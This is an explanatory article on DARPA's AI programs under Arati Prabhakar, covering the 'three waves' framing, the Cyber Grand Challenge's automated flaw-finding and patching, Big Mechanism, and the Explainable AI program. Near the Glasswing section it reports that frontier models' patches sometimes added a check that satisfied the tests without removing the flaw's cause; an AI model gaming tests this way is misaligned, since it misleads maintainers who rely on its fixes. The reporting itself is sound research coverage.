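# Arati Prabhakar's DARPA directorship and its AI programs, 2012–2017

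## What did Prabhakar run at DARPA, and what were its three waves of AI?

Arati Prabhakar, an American engineer and applied physicist, directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, from July 30, 2012 to January 20, 2017. Machine learning spread quickly through commercial products and military projects in those years, and DARPA contributed to both. The agency staged the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines that found and repaired software flaws without human help, and planned Explainable AI (XAI), a program to make learned models understandable to their users. Its officials, including Prabhakar, also began to describe artificial intelligence as arriving in three "waves", a scheme that explained both why DARPA was funding the current generation of AI and why the agency did not fully trust it.

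Prabhakar had worked at DARPA before becoming its director, though AI was not her research field. According to the Department of War's official biography, *Arati Prabhakar*, she joined the agency as a program manager in 1986, worked on semiconductors and became the founding director of its Microelectronics Technology Office. She later ran the National Institute of Standards and Technology and spent ten years as a venture investor in Silicon Valley.

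### How DARPA chooses its programs

President Eisenhower founded the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its task is to spur the development of technologies that keep the US military ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). It has no laboratories and pays companies, universities and other outside teams, which it calls "performers", to do the research. Urban's *DARPA S&T Program* (2016) lists 201 staff in one building in Virginia, about 250 programs and a budget of roughly $3 billion a year.

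Ninety-eight of those 201 people were program managers, officials on short fixed terms who conceive a research program, win approval for it and run it. DARPA's own account, *Innovation at DARPA* (2016), describes the approval process. The program manager visits researchers, reads the literature and builds a case that answers the questions George Heilmeier, the director in the mid-1970s, wrote for every new proposal: what the program is trying to do, without jargon; how people do it today; what is new in the approach; who would care if it worked; what it risks and costs; and which midterm and final "exams" would show success. The program manager defends the answers first within one of the agency's technical offices and then before an agency-wide council, often over months of revision. The director and deputy director make the final decision. DARPA deliberately avoids a committee vote, on the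 theory that committees settle for the least objectionable idea.

A director under these rules selects far more programs than she invents. John Launchbury, who headed DARPA's Information Innovation Office from 2015, said in the same document that "nothing happens unless a program manager is passionate about it." This account flatters the agency, and practice has varied. Anthony Tether, director from 2001 to 2009, steered programs from the top much more than most directors did. Still, the account gives a reasonable basis for assigning credit. Prabhakar can take credit for approving the programs that began in her term, continuing inherited ones, and defending the budget. In *Department of Defense Fiscal Year 2017 Science and Technology Programs*, Prabhakar (2016) told a House subcommittee that the budget had fallen 20 percent in real terms between fiscal years 2009 and 2013. Credit for the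 technical ideas belongs to program managers such as Mike Walker (the Cyber Grand Challenge), David Gunning (XAI) and Paul Tilghman (a contest in sharing radio spectrum), and credit for the results belongs to the teams that did the work.

Credit also depends on timing. *Powerful But Limited*, Prabhakar's 2016 slide deck, gives dates for many of the agency's language and learning programs, so they can be roughly sorted by date.

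| Relation to her term | AI work |
|---|---|
| Inherited | Personalized Assistant that Learns (2005); Deep Learning (2010); Robust Automatic Transcription of Speech (2010) |
| Dated 2012, the year she arrived | Broad Operational Language Translation; Deep Exploration and Filtering of Text, for finding facts in large document collections |
| Begun and active in her term | Memex (2013), for searching the deep web; Cyber Grand Challenge (final in August 2016); Big Mechanism (2015), for building causal models from research papers; Communicating with Computers (2015) |
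| Begun or planned in her term, mostly carried out later | Spectrum Collaboration Challenge (launched in April 2016); XAI (planned from 2015, run from 2017 to 2021) |

DARPA was already funding its deep learning program two years before Prabhakar took over, which makes it harder to credit her with the boom.

### The three waves

The slides describe intelligence as an ability to process information, with four parts: perceiving rich and subtle information, learning within an environment, abstracting to create new meanings, and reasoning to plan and decide. They sort AI by how well it does each.

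First-wave AI rests on "handcrafted knowledge". Engineers write rules that represent what experts know about a narrow, well-defined domain, and the computer reasons over them. In tax software, the standard example, tax lawyers and accountants supply the rules, and the program applies them to a taxpayer's facts. Such a program cannot learn and handles uncertainty badly. Writing the rules is also slow and expensive, as Highnam (2019), speaking for DARPA, told a Senate committee.

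Second-wave AI uses "statistical learning". Engineers build a statistical model for a specific problem and train it on large amounts of data. The slides list image recognition, Apple's assistant Siri and the Go-playing program AlphaGo as examples. These systems classify and predict with great subtlety, but according to the slides, they have no grasp of context and minimal ability to reason.

In the third wave, "contextual adaptation", DARPA hoped engineers would create systems that build explanatory models of real-world phenomena, learn and reason as they meet new tasks, and communicate naturally with people.

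The slides placed each wave on an "intelligence scale" for the four abilities. Launchbury put his ratings into words in an article version of his own presentation, Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017):

| Ability | First wave | Second wave | Third wave (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Poor | Very good | Perceives the world through its model |
| Learning | None | Very good, given suitable data | Learns how to structure the model |
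| Abstracting | None | No new ability | Might begin to |
| Reasoning | Very good in a narrow domain | Minimal | Reasons and decides with the model |

The second column depends on how machine learning works. Prabhakar defined it for Congress as "computer algorithms that can learn from and make predictions from data." Launchbury described a neural network, the most common kind of learned model, as a stack of perhaps twenty layers of simple calculations, each feeding the next, and called such networks "spreadsheets on steroids." In his account, the numbers in these calculations start out random, so the first answers are wrong. The training procedure compares each answer with the right one, then works back through the layers and adjusts the numbers so that the answer would have been slightly closer. It repeats this for 50,000 or 100,000 examples.

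Geometry helps explain why this works. Each photograph can be thought of as a point in a space with a great many dimensions. Photographs of one person's face form a clump, tangled up with the clumps for other faces. Each layer of the network stretches and squashes the space a little, until the clumps are separate at the last layer. Nobody has written a rule for recognizing a face, and the finished network contains no statement of what a face is.

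Prabhakar used DARPA's own desert race as evidence that some problems need this approach. In 2004 the agency invited teams to send driverless vehicles over about 140 miles of dirt tracks in California and Nevada. No vehicle finished, and by Launchbury's account none got further than eight miles. The vehicles followed their satellite-navigation waypoints accurately, but they missed real obstacles or detected ones that were not there. A dark shape ahead might be a rock or a shadow. An engineer can easily write the rule "steer around rocks", but cannot list every way a rock differs from a shadow in a stream of sensor readings. In 2005 five vehicles completed the course. According to the slides, the change came from a probabilistic algorithm that interpreted the incoming sensor data, learned the terrain and mapped the best surface to drive on.

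The diagnosis fits the 2004 failure, because the vehicles could already navigate, which rules handle well, but could not perceive their surroundings well enough. The two races were not a controlled experiment, though, since the teams also had another year to improve everything else. Statistical methods did not replace handwritten rules everywhere. Prabhakar described the first wave in her slides as "still advancing", and Launchbury cited the Cyber Grand Challenge as proof of its relevance, because analyzing computer code requires the step-by-step logic that such systems are good at.

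### The toothbrush and the baseball bat

Prabhakar made this argument at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on May 2, 2016. Defense One's *Pentagon research chief* (2016) reported her view that AI was very valuable for military purposes but "still quite fundamentally limited." She showed two pictures with machine-written captions; the slides credit the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li. One caption correctly described a construction worker in an orange safety vest working on a road. The other picture showed a baby clutching a toothbrush, and its caption read "a young boy is holding a baseball bat."

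Prabhakar granted that machines had become statistically better than people at identifying images, but she objected that when they failed, they were "wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong." Armies have long experience of the mistakes tired or frightened people make and build procedures around them, but that experience helps little with a system whose mistakes follow no familiar pattern. Launchbury's phrase for the same problem was "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable." One funny caption cannot show how often such errors happen, and Breaking Defense, whose reporter gave a grimmer example of a robot mistaking a civilian's broom for a rifle, pointed out that experienced soldiers have made that kind of mistake too.

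Her conclusion was to be choosy about applications. She favored three in particular.

The first was radar countermeasures. A US military aircraft carried a library of jamming signals, each matched to a known enemy radar. Building a countermeasure to an unfamiliar radar could take years, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported from the talk. DARPA wanted the aircraft itself to scan the spectrum, characterize the new signal, generate a jamming signal and judge whether the jamming was working. Urban said the goal was to do this in seconds to minutes.

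Spectrum sharing posed a similar problem in peacetime. Regulators assign each class of radio device a fixed band, which goes unused when those devices aren't transmitting. A week before the talk, DARPA had launched the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, a contest with a $2 million prize, to develop radios that could coordinate frequencies among themselves in fractions of a second. DARPA planned the final for 2020.

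She also praised Sea Hunter, a 130-foot unmanned ship for tracking quiet diesel-electric submarines. DARPA designed it to cross thousands of kilometers of open sea over several months while obeying the international rules for preventing collisions. In May 2016 this was still a design goal, since open-water testing was not due to begin until that summer.

The radio examples suit second-wave AI because, as Breaking Defense explained, people cannot sense radio waves, so the machine is not competing with human eyesight. But in a separate interview after the talk, Prabhakar told the trade publication GCN that a self-driving car that relied on sophisticated image understanding might be "imperfect in some dangerous ways", according to Route Fifty's *DARPA director clear-eyed and cautious on AI*. In an earlier interview, Breaking Defense's *Faster Than Thought*, she said that much of deep learning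 lacked a rigorous theoretical foundation. When the reporter asked how a commander would avoid becoming a rubber stamp for a computer's recommendations, she called trust in such systems one of the biggest issues.

### Causal models of cancer

Prabhakar told the Atlantic Council that she wanted third-wave machines to explain themselves and state their limits, apply what they had learned in one domain to another, and help people build causal models. When two things rise together, a doctor can use a causal model to predict what should happen if a drug blocks one of them, which the correlation alone doesn't show.

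Big Mechanism was DARPA's attempt to build such models automatically. *Automated detection of discourse segment and experimental types*, a paper from Big Mechanism, lists the program's three parts as reading, assembly and reasoning. Software extracted statements about molecules from published articles, organized them, and combined them into a working account of the signaling pathways involved in cancer. By 2016 Prabhakar could show a network of influences that a machine had generated from 1,000 research papers.

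In an essay for WIRED, Prabhakar described how two Harvard Medical School researchers, Peter Sorger and Ben Gyori, used a system of this kind to study why a powerful melanoma drug stops helping patients after a few months. They knew the loss of effect coincided with increased activity in two genes, but too many other factors acted on those genes to identify a cause. They typed in a hypothesis about how three proteins interact. The computer turned it into hundreds of differential equations, which describe how fast the amount of each molecule changes, and ran the resulting model. The output matched only some of the observations, so the researchers typed in an idea about two more proteins. Prabhakar wrote that the revised model predicted exactly what happens in patients.

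The research paper behind this story, *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly*, makes a more modest claim about a model of drug resistance in melanoma cells with a particular mutation. People supplied the hypotheses, a language-reading program converted the English sentences into a structured form, and the team's software, INDRA, matched them to a library of known types of biochemical mechanism and assembled the equations according to policies the user chose. This is an impressive tool for working out the consequences of an idea, and it constructs explanatory models, as the third-wave definition requires. It is further from meeting the other half of that definition, which calls for a system that learns and reasons by itself as it meets new tasks.

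Machine reading could also help researchers make new discoveries. In *Large-scale automated machine reading discovers new cancer-driving mechanisms*, Valenzuela-Escárcega, Babur and colleagues (2018) combined pathways curated by human experts with pathway fragments that their software had extracted from papers. They found many previously unidentified groups of mutually exclusive alterations in seven cancer types. A tumor tends to have only one alteration from such a group, which hints that any one of them may be enough to drive the disease.

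### Who devised the scheme, and does it hold?

Launchbury seems to have used the three waves scheme before Prabhakar did. Many people know it from a video that DARPA released in early 2017, in which he presents it. Prabhakar's slides are older than the video. They include Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that internet users taught to be offensive in March 2016, and she was speaking publicly of first, second and third waves by that May. But in an abstract for a talk about eight years later, on Galois' *John Launchbury* page, Launchbury writes that he started talking about three waves in 2015, partly to put his office's research into context. In a September 2016 blog post, *three waves of ai*, an AI researcher who had heard him present the scheme also credits him with it. The 2015 date rests only on Launchbury's own recollection, but there is no evidence that Prabhakar used the scheme earlier.

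The two versions differ mostly in emphasis. Launchbury added a second kind of failure, in which an engineer makes a tiny, calculated change to a picture of a panda and the vision system becomes 99 percent sure it shows a gibbon. He also stressed that second-wave systems need a lot of data, perhaps 50,000 examples to learn handwriting when a child needs one or two. He thought a model of how the hand moves to form each numeral could let a system learn from about as few examples as a child. In his view, the third wave would come from combining the first two.

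*Third Wave AI?*, a post on the blog *Conscious Entities*, objects to the whole three-wave framework. It calls the framework "a bit of a rhetorical trick" that makes a contentious history look much simpler and leaves out the dead ends and the "winters" when enthusiasm collapsed. Because two waves have already passed, a third seems inevitable, and readers ask when it will come instead of whether it can.

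The dates partly support this. A timeline from MIT Lincoln Laboratory dates a computer simulation of neural networks to 1957 and convolutional neural networks, the kind behind much modern image recognition, to 1989. Both dates are hard to reconcile with Highnam's (2018) *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which assigned handcrafted knowledge to the 1960s through the 1980s and machine learning to the period from the 1990s on. This is less of a problem for Prabhakar's version, because her definitions separate techniques and don't date the waves. It remains useful for classifying methods, and *three waves of ai* also finds it useful, while conceding that the boundaries are not sharp.

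The charge of false inevitability is harder to answer. Engineers had already built the systems in the first two waves, but the third was a list of capabilities they wanted. Even a sympathetic reader could choose a different list. The same blog post kept contextual adaptation, left out explanation and causal models, and proposed calling the third wave "continual learning", the specialty of a company the post's author had co-founded.

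## How did the Cyber Grand Challenge's machines find and repair software flaws?

A flaw in a program can let an attacker crash it, read secret data or take over the computer running it. When program manager Mike Walker launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013, specialists found and repaired such flaws by hand, often spending weeks or months on one problem. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) called for teams to build cyber reasoning systems, machines that would find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove that the flaws were real and repair them, all without human help.

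Walker borrowed the format from capture the flag, a security contest in which teams defend their own software and attack their rivals'. Every team runs the same flawed programs, so a team that finds a flaw can fix it in its own copy and exploit it in everyone else's.

### The qualifier

Davidson, whose team built the eventual runner-up, reports in *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (2017) that 104 teams entered and 28 took part in the qualifying event on June 3, 2015. Each machine had 24 hours to analyze 131 programs, every one with at least one planted flaw. DARPA supplied the programs as compiled machine instructions, without the source code that programmers write.

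A good patch had to leave the program working at close to its normal speed. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes a system that found flaws in 65 of the programs and patched 94, yet finished ninth when only seven could advance. Its patches slowed the programs more than the company had expected. In the company's own tests, its worst patching method added 33 percent to processor time, but DARPA measured a median of 76 percent, using tools it had kept secret to prevent gaming. By the company's measurements, the system would have come second.

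Shellphish, a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and one of the seven finalists, had built its entry in a few weeks. The team admitted in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) that the system "crashed more than the binaries it was supposed to crash." DARPA gave the team $750,000 to build a proper system for the final.

### A simplified operating system

The test programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA created for the contest. Programs use system calls to request services from an operating system, such as opening a file or sending data over a network. DECREE had seven system calls, compared with more than 300 in Linux. They let a program end, send data, receive data, wait for data, obtain memory, release memory and produce random numbers. It had no files, so a program could not store anything from one run to the next.

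DARPA wanted the teams to work on analyzing programs. A tool that reasons about a program also has to account for whatever the operating system might do in response to each call, and modeling all of Linux would have taken much of the available time. Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE, the contest's simplified operating system, did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the day. Their view also implies that the machines were far from able to handle ordinary software.

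### From a strange input to a patch

The machines looked for flaws mainly by fuzzing, which means running a program repeatedly on automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. Shellphish's fuzzer recorded which jumps between blocks of code each input caused. When an input caused a new jump, the fuzzer kept that input and varied it further, and so reached code deeper in the program.

Fuzzing is fast but struggles with exact conditions. Suppose a program reads a four-byte number, *x*, and runs a certain piece of code only if 3*x* + 7 equals 1,000,000,003. Only one of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of *x* works. Symbolic execution handles this case easily. It treats the input as an unknown rather than a particular number, collects the conditions along a path through the code, and gives them to an equation solver, which returns 333,333,332.

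Symbolic execution becomes impractical when a program has too many paths. Each yes-or-no branch can double the number, so 40 branches in a row can produce about a trillion paths. Shellphish therefore had its fuzzer explore first and used symbolic execution only along the paths that the fuzzer had marked as interesting, to find inputs that would get past the next obstacle. The fuzzer then took over again. Mayhem, which won the final, combined the methods in a similar way. Brumley (2018), whose company built Mayhem, reported in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that fuzzing found 67 percent of its bugs and symbolic execution 33 percent. These figures understate symbolic execution's contribution, because it often got the fuzzer to the right part of the program.

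A crash shows that a program has a flaw, but not that an attacker could use it. To confirm a flaw in the final, a machine had to submit a "proof of vulnerability", a small program that attacked the flawed one in one of two ways. The proof could crash the flawed program while forcing agreed values into two of the processor's registers, which stood in for taking control of the computer. Alternatively, it could make the flawed program leak four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data, which stood in for theft. Such a proof is useful to both defenders and attackers, and Prabhakar made the same point about cyber capabilities in 2024.

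Machines could then repair the program in two ways. Generic hardening added protections throughout the code without requiring the machine to know where the flaws were, while a point patch added a safety check at a specific flaw. Mayhem produced several candidate patches for each program and replayed automatically generated tests to see whether they broke or slowed anything. It then compared the results and decided whether any patch was worth installing.

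### When a patch costs more than it saves

That decision depended on the scoring. The 2014 rules left the final's formula to be announced later. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, who helped to design it, explain how its parts worked. For each service (one of the networked test programs that a machine had to defend) in each round:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

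Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two measures, one for how much of the program still worked and one for its performance. A patch could add 5 percent to running time or memory use without penalty, but the score fell steeply beyond that. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service during the round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 + *n*/6, where *n* was how many of its six rivals the machine successfully attacked through the same service.

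Patching a service also meant that it scored zero in the round when the patch went in, and that rivals could download the patched program and study it.

If a defender has no attack of its own, its evaluation score stays at 1. An unpatched service that rivals break into every round then earns 100 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 100 points a round, or 1,000 over ten rounds. If a patch stops the attacks but slows or breaks the program enough to cut availability to 0.5, the service earns nothing for one round and 100 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 100 points in each of the other nine. The total is 900, so the defender loses 100 points by fixing the flaw.

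| Choice | Total if rivals break in every round | Total if nobody breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the flaw alone | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Install a perfect patch | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Install a patch that halves availability | 900 | 900 |

In the final, the machines broke into only 20 of the 82 sets of test programs, and Price and colleagues concluded that teams would have scored more by patching only after an attack succeeded. Mayhem came closest to doing this. Brumley wrote that if a patch added more than 5 percent overhead, it might be better to keep running the flawed original unless someone seemed to be attacking it.

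### The final

Seven machines with no network connection to the outside world competed in a Las Vegas hotel on August 4, 2016, in front of about 5,000 people. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, the contest ran for 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours. The scores below come from *The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016), which extracted them from DARPA's data, and the rankings come from Davidson.

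| Machine (team) | Score | Prize | Defense | Offense | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | $2 million | 6th | 6th | 1st |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | $1 million | 1st | 4th | 2nd |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | $750,000 | 2nd | 1st | 5th |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | None | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | None | 4th | 2nd | 6th |
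| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | None | 7th | 7th | 3rd |
| Crspy (disekt) | 236,248 | None | 5th | 5th | 7th |

Mayhem, the winner, ranked sixth at both defense and offense, partly because it stopped working. fuzyll wrote that it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data, and the scores suggest that the trouble began earlier. fuzyll also calculated what a hypothetical eighth machine would have scored by installing no patches and launching no attacks. Mayhem beat that score comfortably in the early rounds but never in the last 58, though its early lead was large enough to win. Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* also reported a crash, which makes a breakdown likelier than TechBeacon's speculation that Mayhem stopped because it calculated that further patching was too risky.

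A hypothetical machine that did nothing would have scored an estimated 258,500, more than five of the seven finalists and enough for third place and $750,000. The estimate is probably generous, because some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked on unpatched ones. Mechanical Phish's team said that its machine landed more successful attacks than any other but lost points because of its strategy.

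Mayhem then entered the human capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, the hacking conference that opened the next day. Walker expected it to come last, saying that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking." It finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, close behind the 14th-placed team's 73,368. The winners, Plaid Parliament of Pwning from Carnegie Mellon University, scored 113,555. Brumley wrote that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

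Brumley also mentored the winning team, so he could closely compare its students with Mayhem. At one point the students suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it, because that required tracking an extremely complicated program state. Mayhem produced the exploit in a fraction of a second. But people were better at guessing where to look, and they could invent new kinds of attack, while Mayhem looked only for the kinds its programmers had specified.

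### Why the machines relied on program analysis

That limitation is typical of what DARPA called first-wave AI, systems that reason over rules written by people. The contest rules listed techniques teams should build on, including symbolic execution, constraint solving, data-flow tracking and fuzzing. In all of them, experts specify in advance how processor instructions behave and what counts as a violation, and none requires a model trained on many examples.

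This approach suited the task because a processor instruction, unlike the rocks and shadows of DARPA's desert race, has an exact meaning. A tool can therefore work out its consequences step by step. The scoring also required exactness, since a machine earned attack points only for an exploit that worked. A statistical model's estimate that a function was 90 percent likely to contain a flaw would not have earned any by itself.

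Fuzzing fits the category less neatly because it works by trial and error, using feedback from each run. But a fuzzer finds useful inputs for one program rather than building a general model of what flawed code looks like, as second-wave AI would.

### Did the contest prove its point?

Walker said in DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) that the event provided "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible." He compared this limited success to the Wright brothers' short first flight.

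The organizers had included re-creations of famous flaws, and Davidson reported that machines identified and patched versions of Heartbleed, the flaw behind the Slammer worm, and a flaw in the mail program Sendmail in under five minutes. The original Heartbleed had gone undiscovered in widely used encryption software for more than two years. According to TechBeacon, Xandra also found a flaw that the contest's designers did not know about.

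But the machines exploited only about a quarter of the 82 test programs, all of which were exploitable. Each program's author had to supply a working proof for every planted flaw. The final was also a poor test of patching. In the qualifier, DARPA had run the authors' proofs against every patch, but in the final it used only rivals' attacks. A patch could therefore fail to fix a flaw that no rival had found and still lose no points for security.

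The programs' small size also distorted the contest. Some used so little memory that a modest patch would have looked like a huge increase, so the organizers padded them with an embedded PDF and a pointless calculation over it. Teams discovered that they could delete the padding and use the freed resources for generic hardening, although the scoring was meant to reward patches for specific flaws. One team planted a decoy flaw in its patched programs, and rivals wasted attacks on it.

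Walker's claim holds if "proof of principle" means that a machine can go from an unfamiliar program to an installed patch without a person. The rules had set a higher goal, reasoning abilities "exceeding those of human experts", and Mayhem fell short of it at DEF CON. The contest also did not show that the method would work on large programs running on ordinary operating systems.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

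DARPA took up that question in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest it ran with a civilian counterpart, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health. The contest ended in August 2025. The machines were again autonomous, but they no longer attacked one another. They worked on real open-source projects, had access to the source code, and could use large language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to lkmidas (2025), a participant, the organizers' software sent each machine tasks and received its answers, and the machines had to run for up to ten days in the final round.

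In the 2024 semifinal, DARPA (2024) reported, the machines found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the final, which covered 54 million lines of code:

| Measure | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Share of planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

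The machines took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of these, all in Java programs, and none of the six in C, according to CyberScoop. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits, which had missed the 2016 final because of its slow patches, came second and won $3 million.

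These results are stronger evidence than those of 2016, because the machines worked on software that people use and some of the flaws were real. The program manager, Andrew Carney, told Cybersecurity Dive that teams had used language models "alongside traditional dynamic and static analysis techniques." In DARPA's terms, the machines combined first-wave and second-wave AI.

### Discovery outruns repair

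Language models' success rate on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of the results.

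By November 2 the project had produced 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 appeared in the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Removing duplicates and withdrawn reports left 5,276 entries. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of them to the software's maintainers and had yet to report another 193. Only 217 were marked as fixed. The gap between findings and fixes was also widening. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck counted nearly 12,000 new findings and 15 new fixes since early September.

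Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out patches that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Anthropic has said that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times the usual number of patches. The low count of fixes therefore describes open-source software, where volunteers do much of the maintenance, better than it describes the project as a whole.

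In the Cyber Grand Challenge, each machine confirmed its own findings and installed its own patches. In open-source software, people still do much of this work. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It has since sent many unverified reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them, leaving the maintainers to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

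Automatic patching would relieve the maintainers only if they could trust the patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom produced a complete fix that left the program's behavior unchanged. They often closed one route to the flaw and left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Six deliberately difficult cases cannot show how well models repair routine flaws, but a maintainer who receives such a patch still has to understand the flaw before accepting it.

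## Did the Explainable AI program help people understand AI systems?

DARPA designed and launched the Explainable AI (XAI) program under Prabhakar, but the research took place after she left. The agency began planning in 2015, published its call for proposals on August 10, 2016, and briefed bidders the next day. The teams worked from May 2017 until 2021. DARPA counted XAI among the programs it expected to lead to third-wave AI.

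DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, attributed the problem partly to AI's success. First-wave programs could print the chain of inferences behind a conclusion. Learned models worked better but built internal representations that people could not read.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his 2016 slides for bidders, program manager David Gunning described a user who receives a recommendation and wants to know why the system made it, why it did not choose something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. An intelligence analyst, for example, has to decide which of a system's alerts are false alarms. DARPA wanted such users to trust the system "appropriately", which includes distrusting it when it is likely to be wrong.

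### Eleven teams and an assumed trade-off

Researchers in the program would develop explainable models, build interfaces to present the models' reasons to users, and study the psychology of explanation to learn what makes an explanation work. They would test the results in two areas. In data analytics, a system picked out items of interest from images, video and other data, and an analyst decided which to pursue. In autonomy, a system learned to control something like a simulated drone, and an operator decided which future missions to give it.

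*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, lists 11 funded teams that built systems and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, that worked on the psychology. Some counts leave out the psychologists and give 11 teams. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work. DARPA had told bidders to expect $800,000 to $2 million a year for each development team.

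DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Its chart put decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, at the explainable end and deep learning at the accurate end. The program was supposed to find methods that did well on both, and DARPA suggested three strategies:

- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network so that it learns more understandable features or produces explanations. One system captioned a photograph of a downy woodpecker by pointing out its black and white plumage and the red spot on its crown.
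- **Interpretable models** replace the network with something people can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules.
- **Model induction** treats the finished model as a black box, experiments on it and infers an approximate explanation.

The teams' approaches varied widely, according to Gunning's 2017 program update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Rutgers University explained a classification by choosing training examples that resembled the new case and others that did not. Charles River Analytics, a research company, experimented on a trained model to build a causal account of its behavior. Researchers at MIT, working on a team led by Raytheon BBN, labeled individual neurons in an image network with the concepts they seemed to detect.

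### How RISE explains a picture

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a model-induction method that the program partly funded. The three worked at Boston University, which belonged to the team led by the University of California, Berkeley. RISE produces a saliency map, a picture showing which parts of an input most affected a model's output. It hides random parts of an image, records the model's score for each altered version, and gives each pixel the average score of the versions in which it stayed visible:

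S(λ) = [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

Here λ is a pixel, N is the number of random masks, and Mᵢ(λ) is 1 if mask *i* shows the pixel and 0 if it hides it. The term f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) is the model's score for the masked image. E[M] is the chance that a mask shows a given pixel, so N × E[M] is the expected number of masks that show it. Dividing by that number turns the sum into an average.

Suppose a photograph contains a black sheep, a white sheep and some grass, and a classifier gives it a score of 0.6 for "cow". With only three regions, RISE could try all eight combinations. The scores here are invented:

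| Regions left visible | Score for "cow" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Black sheep | 0.5 |
| White sheep | 0.1 |
| Grass | 0.2 |
| Black sheep and white sheep | 0.4 |
| Black sheep and grass | 0.7 |
| White sheep and grass | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.6 |

The black sheep is visible in four versions, with scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, so its importance is their average, 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.40 for the grass and 0.30 for the white sheep, so the map would highlight the black sheep. These values are meaningful only when compared between regions. The white sheep's value is positive even though it counts slightly against "cow", since the average score rises to 0.35 when the white sheep is hidden.

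Petsiuk and colleagues found a real case in which a standard image classifier reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. A map of the image regions that influenced this result showed that the classifier had mistaken the black sheep for a cow. The researchers suggested that the training data contained too few black sheep, but the map could not confirm this because it did not show how the model made the mistake.

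For real images, RISE tests only a sample of the possible masks. It divides a picture into a seven-by-seven grid, which allows about 563 trillion combinations of hidden and visible cells, and tries 4,000 or 8,000 of them. It blurs the edges of the masks and shifts them at random, because sharp edges and isolated missing pixels can themselves change the model's answer.

To check the maps, Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels in order of supposed importance and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. They also did the reverse, adding the important pixels first to a blurred image. The results for one network were as follows:

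| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME, which fits a simple model around one input | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal values | 0.123 | 0.677 |

RISE did best even though it had no access to the network's internals. But it had to run the model thousands of times for each picture, and some maps were noisy. Petsiuk and colleagues also acknowledged that altering a picture for the tests can create false evidence. For instance, the classifier might label an oval patch of an image on a plain background as a balloon.

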